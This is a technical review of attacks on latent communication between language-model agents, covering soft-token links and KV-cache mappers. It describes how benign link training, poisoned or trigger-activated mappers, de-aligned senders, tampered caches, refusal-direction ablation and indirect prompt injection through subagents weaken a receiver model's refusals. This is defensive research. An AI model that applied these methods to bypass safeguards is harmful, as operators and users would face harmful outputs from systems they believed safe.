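# Attacks on latent communication between language-model agents, and defences against them

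## How agents exchange internal states, and how refusal works

In latent communication, agents built on large language models pass each other internal model states instead of text. An agent is a language model with a role in a larger task, such as drafting or checking a plan, and a multi-agent system has several agents work on the same request. In most such systems, the agents write to each other in ordinary language. People can read these messages, but exchanging them is slow because one model must generate each message token by token and the next must process it from the beginning. In a latent system, one model, the sender, passes vectors it has already computed to another, the receiver, which answers from them. A small component called the link usually converts the sender's states into a form the receiver can use.

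Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but mostly train and test them on text input. In a latent system, the receiver works from internal states that another model computed and a link transformed. An attacker who controls the link or the sending model may be able to get answers that the receiver would refuse to give on its own, without altering the receiver. The extent of this risk depends on what passes between the models and where in a model refusal arises.

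### One request, by text and by internal state

Suppose a user gives a word problem in arithmetic to a system of two agents, a planner and a solver. The planner's software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. That vector is the token's embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token, its hidden state, which draws in information from the tokens before it. From the last layer's hidden state h at the final position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

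p(next token | text so far) = softmax(h W_out)

Here W_out is a matrix of learned weights, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

To draw on earlier tokens, each layer of the model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. When processing a later token, the layer compares that token's query vector with the stored keys and sums the values, weighted by how well their keys match. The keys and values of text already processed do not change, so the model stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. The pass that fills the cache from a prompt is called "prefill", and the token-by-token generation that follows is called "decoding". During decoding, the model can access the prompt only through this cache, so replacing the cache amounts to replacing the text the model has processed.

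In a text handoff, the planner decodes a written plan, and the solver prefills that plan along with the question. In a latent handoff, the planner passes the solver its hidden states or KV cache instead of text, and the solver starts from them.

### Sharing a cache between copies of one model

Exchanging internal states is easiest when both agents run the same model, because one agent's cache already has the right shape and meaning for the other. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system for this case that requires no training. Each agent works for up to 80 steps without producing words, feeding its last hidden state back in as the next input embedding. Hidden states and embeddings have different statistics, so the system first uses a fixed matrix, computed once from the model's input and output tables, to move each state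 back towards the range of ordinary embeddings. When the agent has finished, the system copies the agent's keys and values from every layer and places them in front of the next agent's own, and only the last agent writes text.

With Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the LatentMAS agents used 70.8–83.7% fewer output tokens than agents that exchanged text, and finished about four times as fast. Accuracy changed less. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 96.4% with text and 98.6% with LatentMAS, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 99.1% and 98.8%. The full cache is bulky, however, and *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) points out that it becomes the main thing the agents have to send.

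### Trained links between different models

Two different models cannot swap states this way. Their vectors may differ in length, and even where the lengths agree the same numbers do not mean the same thing. RecursiveMAS, which Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced, bridges the gap with small networks of two kinds. An inner link turns an agent's hidden state into something like one of its own input embeddings, so that it can go on working without words. An outer link carries the result into the input space of another model:

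inner link: R(h) = h + W₂ σ(W₁ h)

outer link: R(h) = W₃ h + W₂ σ(W₁ h)

The W's are matrices and σ is a standard nonlinear function. The term h, or W₃ h, carries most of the content, and the remaining term adds a learned correction. Training changes only these matrices. The inner links first learn to produce vectors that point the same way as the embeddings of correct text. Then the whole chain of agents runs to a final answer, and training uses the error in that answer to adjust all the outer links together. The last agent's states can also return to the first agent for another round. RecursiveMAS has a reported average accuracy gain of 8.3% over other multi-agent and recursive systems, with 34.6–75.6% fewer tokens.

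Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, adopted this kind of link to study its security. They write a single handoff in two steps:

z = f(h), y ~ p(y | q, z)

The link f maps the sender's hidden states h for a query q to a latent message z. The receiver then samples its answer y from a distribution conditioned on both q and z. Training adjusts the parameters of f and leaves the sender and receiver frozen. In practice, z consists of soft tokens, which are continuous vectors used in place of word embeddings. The system writes at most 80 of these vectors per handoff into reserved slots in the receiver's prompt, overwriting the embeddings there. A soft token can be any vector, including one that corresponds to no word, whereas an ordinary prompt can contain only vectors from the embedding table, which has one for each token in the vocabulary.

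Ordinary training makes correct answers more probable by minimising the average of −log p(y | q, z) over pairs of questions and reference answers, here 1,904 mathematics examples. The objective has no term for refusal, and training on it already weakens refusal.

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents send states to which others, and Huzaifa and colleagues tried three. In their two-agent system, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model sends states to a Qwen model of the same size. The sequential system chains a planner, a refiner and a solver, each with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In the mixture system, a mathematics expert and a general expert each send states to an 8-billion-parameter summariser, which writes the answer. Every agent also receives the user's query as text. The links between agents have between 27 and 111 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the models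 they connect. The table compares each system with a version that communicates in text. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Topology | Tokens, text → latent | Seconds, text → latent | MATH500 (%), text → latent | GPQA-Diamond (%), text → latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent | 729 → 511 | 2.65 → 1.96 | 51.5 → 65.3 | 33.7 → 35.7 |
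| Sequential | 1,042 → 501 | 2.30 → 1.84 | 58.3 → 59.5 | 26.6 → 30.2 |
| Mixture | 1,123 → 532 | 8.44 → 3.34 | 80.6 → 76.8 | 34.7 → 43.2 |

Token use fell by 30–53% and time by 20–60%, and accuracy improved in five of the six comparisons. On these measures alone, a developer would have good reason to switch.

### Mappers from one cache to another

With soft tokens, the receiver still prefills the question itself. A mapper converts one model's KV cache into another's, so the receiver can skip prefilling everything the sender has already processed. Mappers usually serve a commercial purpose. A cheap model handles the start of a long conversation, and a larger one takes over when the task gets hard. Without a mapper, the larger model has to process the whole history again.

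The simplest mapper comes from NVIDIA. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, fit it with ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. For each layer of the receiver they select the sender layers that predict it best. They strip from the keys the rotation that encodes each token's position, solve for the weights, and put the receiver's own rotation back afterwards. If X holds the sender's keys or values for a sample of text and Y the receiver's for the same text, the weights are

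W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the size of the penalty. The sample is 500 passages of web text. Both models stay frozen, and the fit involves no gradient training. On four of six model pairs the receiver kept 73–98% of the accuracy it has under native inference, that is, when it reads the text itself with no handoff. On two others it kept only 42–44%. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-in-the-Middle*, put one of those two failures down to the handling of the position rotation. In their own fit the same pair reached 68.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination, against 72.2% natively.

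Whether mapping a cache saves time is more contested. Heo and colleagues found their mapper 2.7 to 25 times faster than a fresh prefill, but did not count the time taken to deliver the mapped cache to the receiver. In *CacheBridge*, Qu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the whole path in a working server and found that the closed-form mapper took about 2.8 times as long as a fresh prefill for a history of 8,000 tokens. Their own mapper, CacheBridge, is also linear but reads far less. Each layer of a model has several sets of keys and values, called heads, and CacheBridge rebuilds each receiver head from one sender head per selected layer. For one pair of models, this cut the mapper's storage from 4,096 to 512 MiB. In a simulated retail-service workload, the average wait for the first token fell by 30–98%, depending on load, while the task success rate stayed about the same.

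Both of these mappers need two models from one family with a shared tokenizer. *Swarm Telepathy* (Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues, 2026) presents SwaT, which works across families. SwaT is a small transformer trained, with both models frozen, to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed and to make the correct continuation likely when the receiver decodes from the substitute. Different tokenizers split the same text in different places, so SwaT aligns the two sequences by character position. It still needs the text, because it starts from the receiver's embeddings of the same document, but the receiver's layers never process it. Across ten model pairs, the receiver scored between 92% and 143% of its native result. The highest score came from an 8-billion-parameter sender and a 3-billion-parameter receiver, so a mapped cache can evidently carry some of the sender's interpretation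 of the text as well as the text itself. This is useful when the sender is the more capable model, but a concern when it is the less safe one.

The approach has since spread to models that mix several kinds of attention. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that, for one pair of models at the slowest setting it timed, the first token arrived after 0.32 seconds instead of 14.9.

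The designs differ in how much of the request the receiver processes itself, which matters for safety. In Huzaifa and colleagues' design, the receiver gets the query in its own tokens, alongside the soft tokens. In Baser and colleagues' experiments, the sender encodes all of the prompt except the last token, and the receiver processes only that token before it begins to answer.

### Where refusal comes from

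Two findings from 2024, both about single models that read text, underlie most of what the 2026 papers say about refusal.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (published at ICLR 2025) that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" tends to continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" tends to continue as help. When they took a model without safety training and only made refusal openings more likely, it became about as safe as an aligned model. An attack that gets a model past its opening words without a refusal will therefore probably get it to comply with a harmful request. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current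 models this way, but its own training method spreads the decision over a longer assessment before the answer, so the decision need not be concentrated in the first few tokens.

Huzaifa and colleagues used this finding to build a diagnostic. They measure how likely the receiver is to open with a refusal, with and without a link, and then force a refusing first word to see whether the rest of a refusal follows. If it does, the link has steered the receiver away from refusing without removing its ability to refuse. Baser and colleagues use the same finding to explain why handoffs are dangerous, since the receiver generates those decisive first tokens from a cache it did not compute.

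The other finding concerns hidden states. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in a chat model's hidden states that largely controls whether it refuses. The calculation is short. In the version that *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses, the direction at a given layer is

r = (mean of h over prompts the model refuses) − (mean of h over prompts it does not refuse)

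If r̂ is r scaled to length one, replacing h with h − (r̂ᵀh) r̂ erases the direction, and replacing h with h + α r̂ strengthens it by α. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer and every token while models responded to 100 harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all of these instructions before the change, but produced unsafe answers after it. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions.

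Later work has complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, though steering along any of them had much the same effect. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. This distinction matters for interpreting the 2026 results of Baser and colleagues, who use the refusal direction as a probe. They measure how far the receiver's state at the last prompt token lies along that direction, on a scale where 0 is the average for harmless prompts and 1 is the average for harmful ones. A low reading suggests that the handoff has lost the signal to refuse, but a high reading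 does not guarantee that the receiver will refuse.

How clearly hidden states reveal harm also depends on the token at which they are measured. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found the clearest signal at the tokens of the assistant header, the fixed marker that opens the model's turn. When the researchers inserted the header again partway through an answer, the hidden states at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text much better than the states at the generated words. In Baser and colleagues' handoffs, all but the last of the original header tokens reach the receiver as mapped keys and values. The receiver computes its final state, from which it picks its first word, largely by attending to them.

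### Benchmarks and judges

Harmful compliance is the extent to which a system fulfils harmful requests instead of refusing them. Researchers usually report it as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of requests that a judge finds the system carried out. Huzaifa and colleagues draw their requests from four public sets: 200 from HarmBench, 313 from StrongREJECT, 100 from JailbreakBench and 520 from AdvBench. Baser and colleagues use the same 313 StrongREJECT requests but a different selection of 240 from HarmBench, 81 of which come with context.

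The judges are language models. HarmBench's classifier is built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and gives a yes-or-no verdict. Its rules exclude vague or minimal responses but count harmful ones that carry warnings. Huzaifa and colleagues apply it to HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. For StrongREJECT they use that benchmark's own evaluator, built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which grades the degree of help. Their headline figure averages the four benchmark results on a scale of 0 to 100, so it mixes three percentages with one graded score. They also use the StrongREJECT evaluator as the reward when they train links by reinforcement learning, so StrongREJECT is a less independent test of those links than the other benchmarks. Baser and colleagues checked the HarmBench classifier against a second judge, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model with rubrics calibrated on hand-labelled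 answers, and the two agreed on nearly every effect reported in the paper.

Benign utility is accuracy on ordinary tasks. Huzaifa and colleagues measure it on the 500 problems of MATH500 and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Baser and colleagues use MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. These tests are needed because a system that produces gibberish or refuses everything can also appear safe. Baser and colleagues also count refusals on 250 safe prompts from XSTest.

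ASR levels are not comparable across benchmarks. Under native inference, before any handoff, Qwen3-32B has an ASR of 18.8% on Baser and colleagues' HarmBench selection and 0.3% on StrongREJECT. Baser and colleagues therefore report most attacks as the percentage-point change in ASR from native inference on the same requests.

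## What an attacker may control

To raise a receiver's ASR, an attacker needs access to some part of the path from the request to the answer. When a model reads text itself, an outsider can usually reach only its input. A handoff adds a sender, a link and a connection between machines, each of which is another place to attack. The table sorts attackers by their access. It draws on the threat models of Baser and colleagues and Huzaifa and colleagues, and on two papers about tampering, *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) and *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026).

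| Attacker | What they know | What they can change | What stays untouched | Plausible route in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text only | Nothing about the models or link | The wording of a request | Models, link, number of handoffs | An ordinary user account |
| Also triggers handoffs | Nothing about the models or link | The wording, and how often the context passes between models | Models and link | A command to switch models, or a prompt that steers the choice of model |
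| Plants text that an agent will read | Nothing about the models or link | A web page, email or document | Models, link, the user's request | Any outside content the agent fetches |
| Supplies the sender | The sender, but not the link's weights | The sender's weights, and so its states | Link and receiver | A public checkpoint, an outside server, another party's agent |
| Poisons the link's training data | Not the operator's own data; for a hidden trigger, copies of both models | Some of the training examples | Models, training objective, remaining data | Outside data or precomputed statistics |
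| Trains or replaces the link | The link's weights and, for training, the receiver's | The link's parameters | Sender and receiver | A third-party link, or access to the training job |
| Alters states in transit | Anything from the cache format to all the weights | Hidden states or caches on their way to the receiver | Receiver, honest agents, any text sent alongside | A serving node, cache store or network path |
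| Optimises prompts through the whole path | The weights of sender, link and receiver | The wording of a request | Models and link | Open-weight models with a published or leaked link |

The attacker with the least access can only send text. In Baser and colleagues' version, the attacker puts a harmful request inside a published jailbreak template, a stock wording that has got other models to answer requests they would normally refuse. An attacker needs little more access to trigger handoffs between models. Coding assistants let users change models by typing a command, and many services have a router, a program that picks a model for each request, whose choice a prompt's wording can influence. Each change of model maps the context again, which can add error. Baser and colleagues tested this by mapping a cache back and forth without generating text in between. Real sessions usually switch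 after a model has written a reply, so the effect there may be smaller or larger.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party, not the user, hides an instruction in something an agent will read. Baser and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose main agent has been hardened against such instructions. The main agent hands a bug report and a linked web page to a cheaper subagent. With text communication, the subagent would reply with a summary. In a latent system, the main agent receives the subagent's cache through a mapper and writes the software patch without processing the page itself.

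A mapper accepts the cache of any model with the right architecture, which makes an attack easier for someone who supplies the sender. An operator could download a de-aligned checkpoint (a saved set of weights) by mistake, and it would work with the existing mapper. Baser and colleagues restricted this attacker to running a public de-aligned model. They treat their results as a lower bound, because an attacker who controls the sending server could write any values into the cache.

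An attacker can poison the training set without seeing the operator's data. The ridge mapper's weights depend on its training text only through XᵀX and XᵀY, which are sums over tokens, so the attacker's examples add terms to both sums whatever the other examples are. Huzaifa and colleagues' attacker adds harmful question-and-answer pairs to the training set but cannot directly alter the link or its objective. Baser and colleagues consider a more ambitious attacker, who wants a mapper that passes the operator's checks and suppresses refusals only when a prompt contains a trigger. An attacker who trains the link directly does not need to hide harmful examples among other people's, and a single change to the link affects every later request.

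In Brito and Baquero's study of tampering, several specialist agents each hold part of the evidence for a question. Each sends a short written statement and a full KV cache to a coordinator, which answers the question. The weakest attacker can only lie in the written statement. A stronger one can also overwrite the cache, and the strongest can compute gradients through the coordinator as well, to find the most damaging changes. Brito and Baquero also distinguish a compromised specialist from an outsider who alters an honest specialist's cache after it is sent. Authentication can catch the outsider, but not a specialist that signs its own malicious cache. Beheshti and Xu, who also study tampering, consider an interceptor who knows everything about their protection scheme except its secret key, and who may forge a cache or replay an old one in answer to a new query. In both papers the attacker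 mainly wants to cause wrong answers, so the results do not measure harmful compliance.

### Why the receiver's safety training is not enough

Most of these attackers never alter the receiver, so it keeps all its safety training. But that training taught it to refuse based on representations it computes from text, and in a cache handoff another model has computed them. The signal that normally triggers a refusal may therefore be weak or missing.

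Defences against prompt injection also depend on which model reads the text. They train a model to represent trusted instructions and outside data differently as it reads. Baser and colleagues isolated this effect in a control using Meta-SecAlign-8B, a Llama model trained to ignore instructions in outside data. They had it answer from the cache of the undefended model it was built from. The two models share an architecture, so there was no mapper that could have introduced errors. The defended model carried out 31.9% of the injected instructions on one benchmark, against 0.4% when it read the text itself, while its accuracy on ordinary tasks barely changed. This is strong evidence that the protection depended on the defended model reading the text itself.

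The argument needs adjusting for soft tokens, because the receiver processes both them and the query through all its own layers. But its safety training does not guarantee that it will still refuse a harmful request when the input also contains vectors unlike any word embedding.

Ordinary safeguards outside the model still help somewhat. An operator can screen a user's prompt before the sender processes it, but Baser and colleagues point out that this cannot show whether the receiver will still refuse when given the mapped cache. The operator can also screen the final answer, which is text in all these systems.

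### What the attacker gains

A de-aligned sender already answers harmful requests, but Baser and colleagues give two reasons why an attacker would still want to target the receiver. The receiver is the larger and more capable model, and the operator relies on its safety.

The paper's experiments give limited support to the first reason, access to the larger model's capability. Both the smaller and the larger model in each of the three families tested have public de-aligned copies, so an attacker who wanted a capable model without refusals could download one. Mapping also reduces the larger model's advantage. With a de-aligned sender, Qwen3-32B scored 69.4% on MMLU, compared with 79.2% natively. The attack also worked when the sender was the larger model, where the receiver adds no capability. Capability would matter more with a closed receiver that has no de-aligned copy. But fitting a mapper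 normally requires the receiver's caches, so the owner of a closed model would have to provide either the mapper or the access needed to make one.

The operator's trust is the better reason. A deployed receiver may have tools, credentials and private data, and its answers go out under the operator's name. This is clearest for prompt injection, where the attacker targets the main agent because it can change the code. It also applies to an attacker who publishes a tampered sender and never submits a request. Any user of the system could then get harmful answers from a model that the operator had tested and believed safe, and routine accuracy checks would probably not reveal the problem.

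An attacker who can overwrite the link on the operator's server can probably overwrite the system prompt or the receiver as well. Someone inside the training job with access to the receiver's weights could retrain the receiver itself. In those cases, the attacker can control the whole system without touching the link, so attacking the link adds little except perhaps a better chance of going unnoticed.

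The link becomes a separate target when it comes from a different supplier than the models. An operator might compare the receiver's weights with the published version and test the model thoroughly in text, then install a downloaded link without either check. That omission would be serious because a mapper writes almost all the information the receiver has about the prompt. The mapper for Baser and colleagues' Ministral pair has about a billion parameters. The mapper's supplier therefore has nearly as much influence over the answers as the receiver's supplier. Poisoned training data is a more realistic route than a break-in because it requires no access to the operator's machines.

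Similar caution applies to attackers who know every weight. Brito and Baquero treat their attacker as an upper bound. They have in mind self-hosted systems, shared open models, and intrusions deep enough to expose the software that runs the model. An intruder who has got that far would often have simpler ways to attack.

### How text channels compare

Attackers can also tamper with communication in text. Baser and colleagues cite *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He and colleagues, 2025) for attacks that alter the messages agents exchange. But the receiver still processes ordinary tokens itself, so its training still applies, and a person or a filter can inspect the message before it arrives.

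A cache is much harder to inspect. In Brito and Baquero's main experiment, the system held about 279 MB of cache per question, alongside a few short written statements. A checking agent that reads only the statements can find them plausible while the caches contain something else. An eavesdropper can also recover text from a cache that looks opaque to the operator. Baser and colleagues recovered prompts from mapped caches by using the fact that a model's first-layer keys and values depend only on the token and its position. With one Qwen mapper, they recovered 94.6% of the tokens in 500 synthetic private records. A defender could recover the text in the same way, but would learn little about changes to the deeper layers.

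Text also makes attacks harder to optimise, though it does not prevent them. A sender chooses one token after another, and gradients do not pass through a discrete choice. An attacker who wants to know how a small change at the sender would affect the receiver's answer therefore has to try many messages or use an approximation. With a latent link, the path from the sender's states to the probabilities of the receiver's next words is continuous, so a single gradient calculation shows the direction in which to change those states. Huzaifa and colleagues need this continuity to train links, and Baser and colleagues need it to optimise prompts through a whole handoff. The prompt still consists of tokens, so even an attacker who knows all the weights has to search over words at that end.

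### Latent links in use at the end of 2026

Moving caches between copies of the same model is already routine. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, a post by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov from April 2026, describes how Cloudflare serves Kimi K2.5, an open model with over a trillion parameters. One group of servers prefills prompts, and another collects the caches and decodes. A shared store lets a prefill server reuse a cache that a different server computed. After Cloudflare separated prefill from decoding, the 90th-percentile time per token fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30.

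Widely available software supports the same practice. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source serving engine vLLM can move caches to ordinary memory, disk storage and other machines, and that a new instance can start from caches in shared storage. A post by vLLM (2026) describes PegaFlow, a cache server that several engines and models can use at once. PegaFlow keeps the models' caches in separate namespaces, but the caches share memory, disks and network.

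Caches in these systems already sit in stores and cross networks where an intruder could alter them, so tampering in transit is the threat closest to present infrastructure. However, none of these systems converts one model's cache for another, and a single company runs Cloudflare's service. The next closest threat is a false sender, which an attacker could supply if an operator let another party run the prefill. The Meta-SecAlign control shows that this attack can work without a mapper when the two models are variants of one base model.

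Transfer between different models is at a much earlier stage. In August 2026, Heo and colleagues wrote that every switch between models in production still required a fresh prefill. Baser and colleagues, citing a November 2026 post by OneTriangle Research, report that mapped prefill is starting to appear as a hosted service. They add that commercial services already fit mappers on data that customers supply and let customers download the weights, the conditions that a poisoner or a supplier of bad links would need. It is unclear how many operators use such services, or whether any company runs soft-token links in a product. The design that Huzaifa and colleagues attack comes from a research system.

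Baser and colleagues quote a KPMG survey in which 25% of large US companies were developing multi-agent systems, and a Gartner forecast that over 60% of such systems will combine agents from different vendors by 2028. Both figures cover all multi-agent systems, including those that communicate in text, so they do not show how common latent links are. Combining agents from different vendors would make it more common for the sender, the link and the receiver to come from different parties, but only if those vendors adopt latent links.

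Baser and colleagues mention no attack on a latent link outside the laboratory, and no such attack has been publicly established. This is weak reassurance, because links between different models are still rare and an operator who does not check incoming states could easily miss an attack.

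## How safety falls without an attacker

Replacing text with internal states can weaken refusal even when nobody is trying to cause harm. Huzaifa and colleagues found this for soft-token links, and Baser and colleagues found it for cache mappers. The two papers use different baselines to measure attacks, so their results treat this loss differently. Huzaifa and colleagues compare an attacked system with the same system using a normally trained link, so their baseline already includes the loss from switching to latent communication. Baser and colleagues compare with native inference, so their attack figures include any loss the mapper causes without an attack.

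### Links trained only on mathematics

In the first comparison, Huzaifa and colleagues kept the models and their roles the same and changed only how the agents communicated. They trained the links on mathematics problems and solutions, with no harmful material. The table gives harmful compliance on each benchmark, first with text and then with the trained links.

| Topology | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | Mean |
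|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent | 4.0 → 39.3 | 8.6 → 36.9 | 4.0 → 36.6 | 1.0 → 11.5 | 4.4 → 31.1 |
| Sequential | 6.0 → 38.8 | 6.4 → 35.0 | 0.0 → 26.7 | 0.2 → 26.1 | 3.2 → 31.7 |
| Mixture | 19.4 → 29.4 | 18.8 → 11.8 | 9.9 → 27.7 | 1.7 → 14.4 | 12.5 → 20.8 |

Compliance rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the sequential system, the number of AdvBench requests that the judge counted as fulfilled rose from about 1 to about 136 out of 520. Averaged over the three topologies, the score rose from 6.7 to 27.9. The exception was the mixture system on StrongREJECT, where the latent version did better than text. That system also had the smallest rise overall. However, it had the worst score with text, the largest receiver and two senders instead of one, and the effects of these differences can't be separated in this comparison.

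Accuracy tests would not have revealed the change, since the same links improved most of those scores.

### Fewer refusals at the first word

To find out what had changed, Huzaifa and colleagues looked at the first token of the receiver's answers in the two-agent system. The probability that the receiver opened with a refusal was 0.82 when it worked alone, 0.84 when it received a text message from the sender, and 0.29 when it used the trained link.

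The link did not weaken refusal before it was trained. The untrained link has the same structure and fills the same slots in the receiver's prompt, but its output has not yet been adjusted to help with anything. With this link, the probability of a refusal opening was 0.94, higher than with no link, and harmful compliance was 8.5, against 9.0 for the receiver alone. The drop in safety therefore comes from what the link learned in training, not just from adding unfamiliar vectors to the prompt.

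The receiver scored 9.0 on its own, while the two-agent system scored 4.4 with text, so the sender's text messages seem to have made the receiver somewhat safer. This is possibly because a safety-trained sender sometimes writes a refusal or a warning, which the receiver reads. If so, losing those messages accounts for about 5 points of the 27-point gap between text and latent communication, and the trained link accounts for the remaining 22.

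Huzaifa and colleagues then forced the receiver to begin its answer with particular words and let it continue freely. Starting with "I" cut harmful compliance from 31.1 to 9.6, "No" cut it to 3.7, "Sorry" cut it to 1.6, and a five-token refusal opening cut it to zero. The researchers describe the single words as recovering 69%, 88% and 95% of the link's effect, but these percentages attribute the whole score of 31.1 to the link. The receiver scores 9.0 alone, so "I" removes about 97% of the increase, even though it could just as well begin an offer to help.

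The receiver can evidently still refuse. Its weights never changed, and once a refusal has begun, the receiver does not return to compliance, even though the soft tokens stay in its context for the whole answer. But the forced openings do not show that the receiver still recognises the request as harmful. Refusal openings worked for Qi, Panda and colleagues even on a model without safety training, so almost any chat model might pass this test. Measuring whether the receiver's hidden states still separate harmful from harmless requests would be more informative. Forcing refusals is also not a usable defence, because the system would refuse harmless questions too.

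*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on protecting code-generating models during fine-tuning, reports that fine-tuning five models' own weights on harmful data lowered their probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Harmful fine-tuning therefore removed nearly all of that probability, while training a link on mathematics removed about two thirds of it in the one receiver tested. The comparison is only rough because the models and prompts differ.

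### Why benign training has this effect

Huzaifa and colleagues offer an explanation but do not claim to have proved it. Every training example rewards completing a task, and none rewards refusing. Because the models are frozen, training can make the reference answers more likely only by changing the soft tokens, and it may settle on soft tokens that push the receiver towards answering whatever it is asked. As a precedent, they cite a 2024 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which found that fine-tuning a single model on harmless data can weaken its refusals.

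A second experiment complicates this explanation. Huzaifa and colleagues trained links on the same mathematics data and from the same untrained starting point, but used reinforcement learning instead of reference answers. The system writes several answers to each problem and receives a score for each, and training adjusts the link to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

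| Topology | Harmful compliance: text | Supervised link | Reinforcement-learning link | MATH500 (%): supervised link | Reinforcement-learning link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent | 4.4 | 31.1 | 7.9 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| Sequential | 3.2 | 31.7 | 19.6 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Mixture | 12.5 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 76.8 | 79.0 |

Reinforcement learning produced safer and more accurate links in all three topologies. Harmful compliance was lower than with text in the mixture system, but still about six times as high as with text in the sequential system.

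Supervised training and reinforcement learning used the same data, which contained no refusals, so the lack of a refusal signal cannot be the whole explanation. The training objective must matter too, probably because the two methods affect the opening of an answer differently. Supervised training raises the probability of every word in a reference solution, including the first, and a solution to a mathematics problem presumably never starts with a refusal. Reinforcement learning only compares answers that the system already gives. Those answers probably open in similar ways, so comparing them does little to change how the receiver begins.

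If this account is right, leaving the first few words of each solution out of the supervised objective should preserve much of the refusal behaviour. The comparison of the two methods does not test that prediction, and the methods may differ in other relevant ways, such as how far they move the link from its starting point. Whatever the explanation, the safer training method did not reduce mathematical accuracy on these benchmarks, although it requires the system to generate several answers to every training problem.

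### Mappers between safety-trained models

With a mapper, the receiver loses its own reading of the prompt, so one might expect a larger effect. Baser and colleagues tested this by sending 240 plain HarmBench requests through handoffs between safety-trained models, without any tampering. They used three pairs of models, each with the smaller model as the sender: Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion, and Ministral 3 with 8 and 14 billion.

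For each pair they fitted four types of mapper: ridge regression, a version of ridge regression that uses a small neural network (MLP), CacheBridge and SwaT. They fitted each type once on educational web text and once on chat conversations, giving 24 settings. The first two rows of the table give each model's own ASR, and the remaining rows give the change in the receiver's ASR, in percentage points, when it answered from the mapped cache.

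| | Qwen3 | Llama 3 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone (ASR, %) | 18.8 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| Sender alone (ASR, %) | 23.3 | 24.6 | 28.8 |
| Ridge, web text | +1.7 | −15.8 | +10.0 |
| Ridge, chat | +8.8 | −7.9 | +9.2 |
| CacheBridge, web text | +1.2 | −12.1 | +5.8 |
| CacheBridge, chat | +6.2 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| MLP, web text | +4.6 | −6.7 | +7.9 |
| MLP, chat | +12.5 | +16.7 | +7.9 |
| SwaT, web text | −7.5 | +13.3 | +12.1 |
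| SwaT, chat | +7.1 | +5.4 | +24.6 |

The rise was statistically significant in 13 of the 24 settings, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests at the 5% level. Baser and colleagues compared the receiver's answers request by request, counting how many changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed the other way. The largest rise was 24.6 points, from 25.0% to 49.6%, in the bigger Ministral model. All 13 rises persisted when the receiver sampled its words instead of always choosing the most likely one.

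In four of the eight Llama settings, the handoff made the receiver significantly safer. Two of these gains, through the ridge mapper fitted on chat and the MLP mapper fitted on web text, did not persist under sampling. The other two appear to be real, and they are not explained by the receiver refusing everything, since the Llama receiver refused between 4.8% and 7.2% of safe prompts through the four mappers, compared with 6.8% natively. A handoff can therefore raise or lower refusal, and an operator cannot predict which from the type of mapper.

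The choice of fitting data is a somewhat better clue to how much safety falls. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model pair and mapper type, ASR rose by 1.2 points when the mapper was fitted on web text and by 8.0 when it was fitted on chat. This is awkward because chat conversations seem like the obvious data for fitting a mapper that will be used in a chat product.

### Neither lost accuracy nor a weaker sender explains it

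Mapping a cache damages it to some degree, but a general loss of ability, including the ability to refuse, does not seem to explain the rise in ASR. Every mapper reduced accuracy on MMLU, by 3.0 to 14.4 points, and some reduced accuracy on GSM8K by as much as 46 points, yet the settings that lost the most accuracy were not the ones where ASR rose most. Across the 24 settings, Baser and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.40 between the loss on GSM8K and the rise in ASR, so larger losses tended to go with smaller rises.

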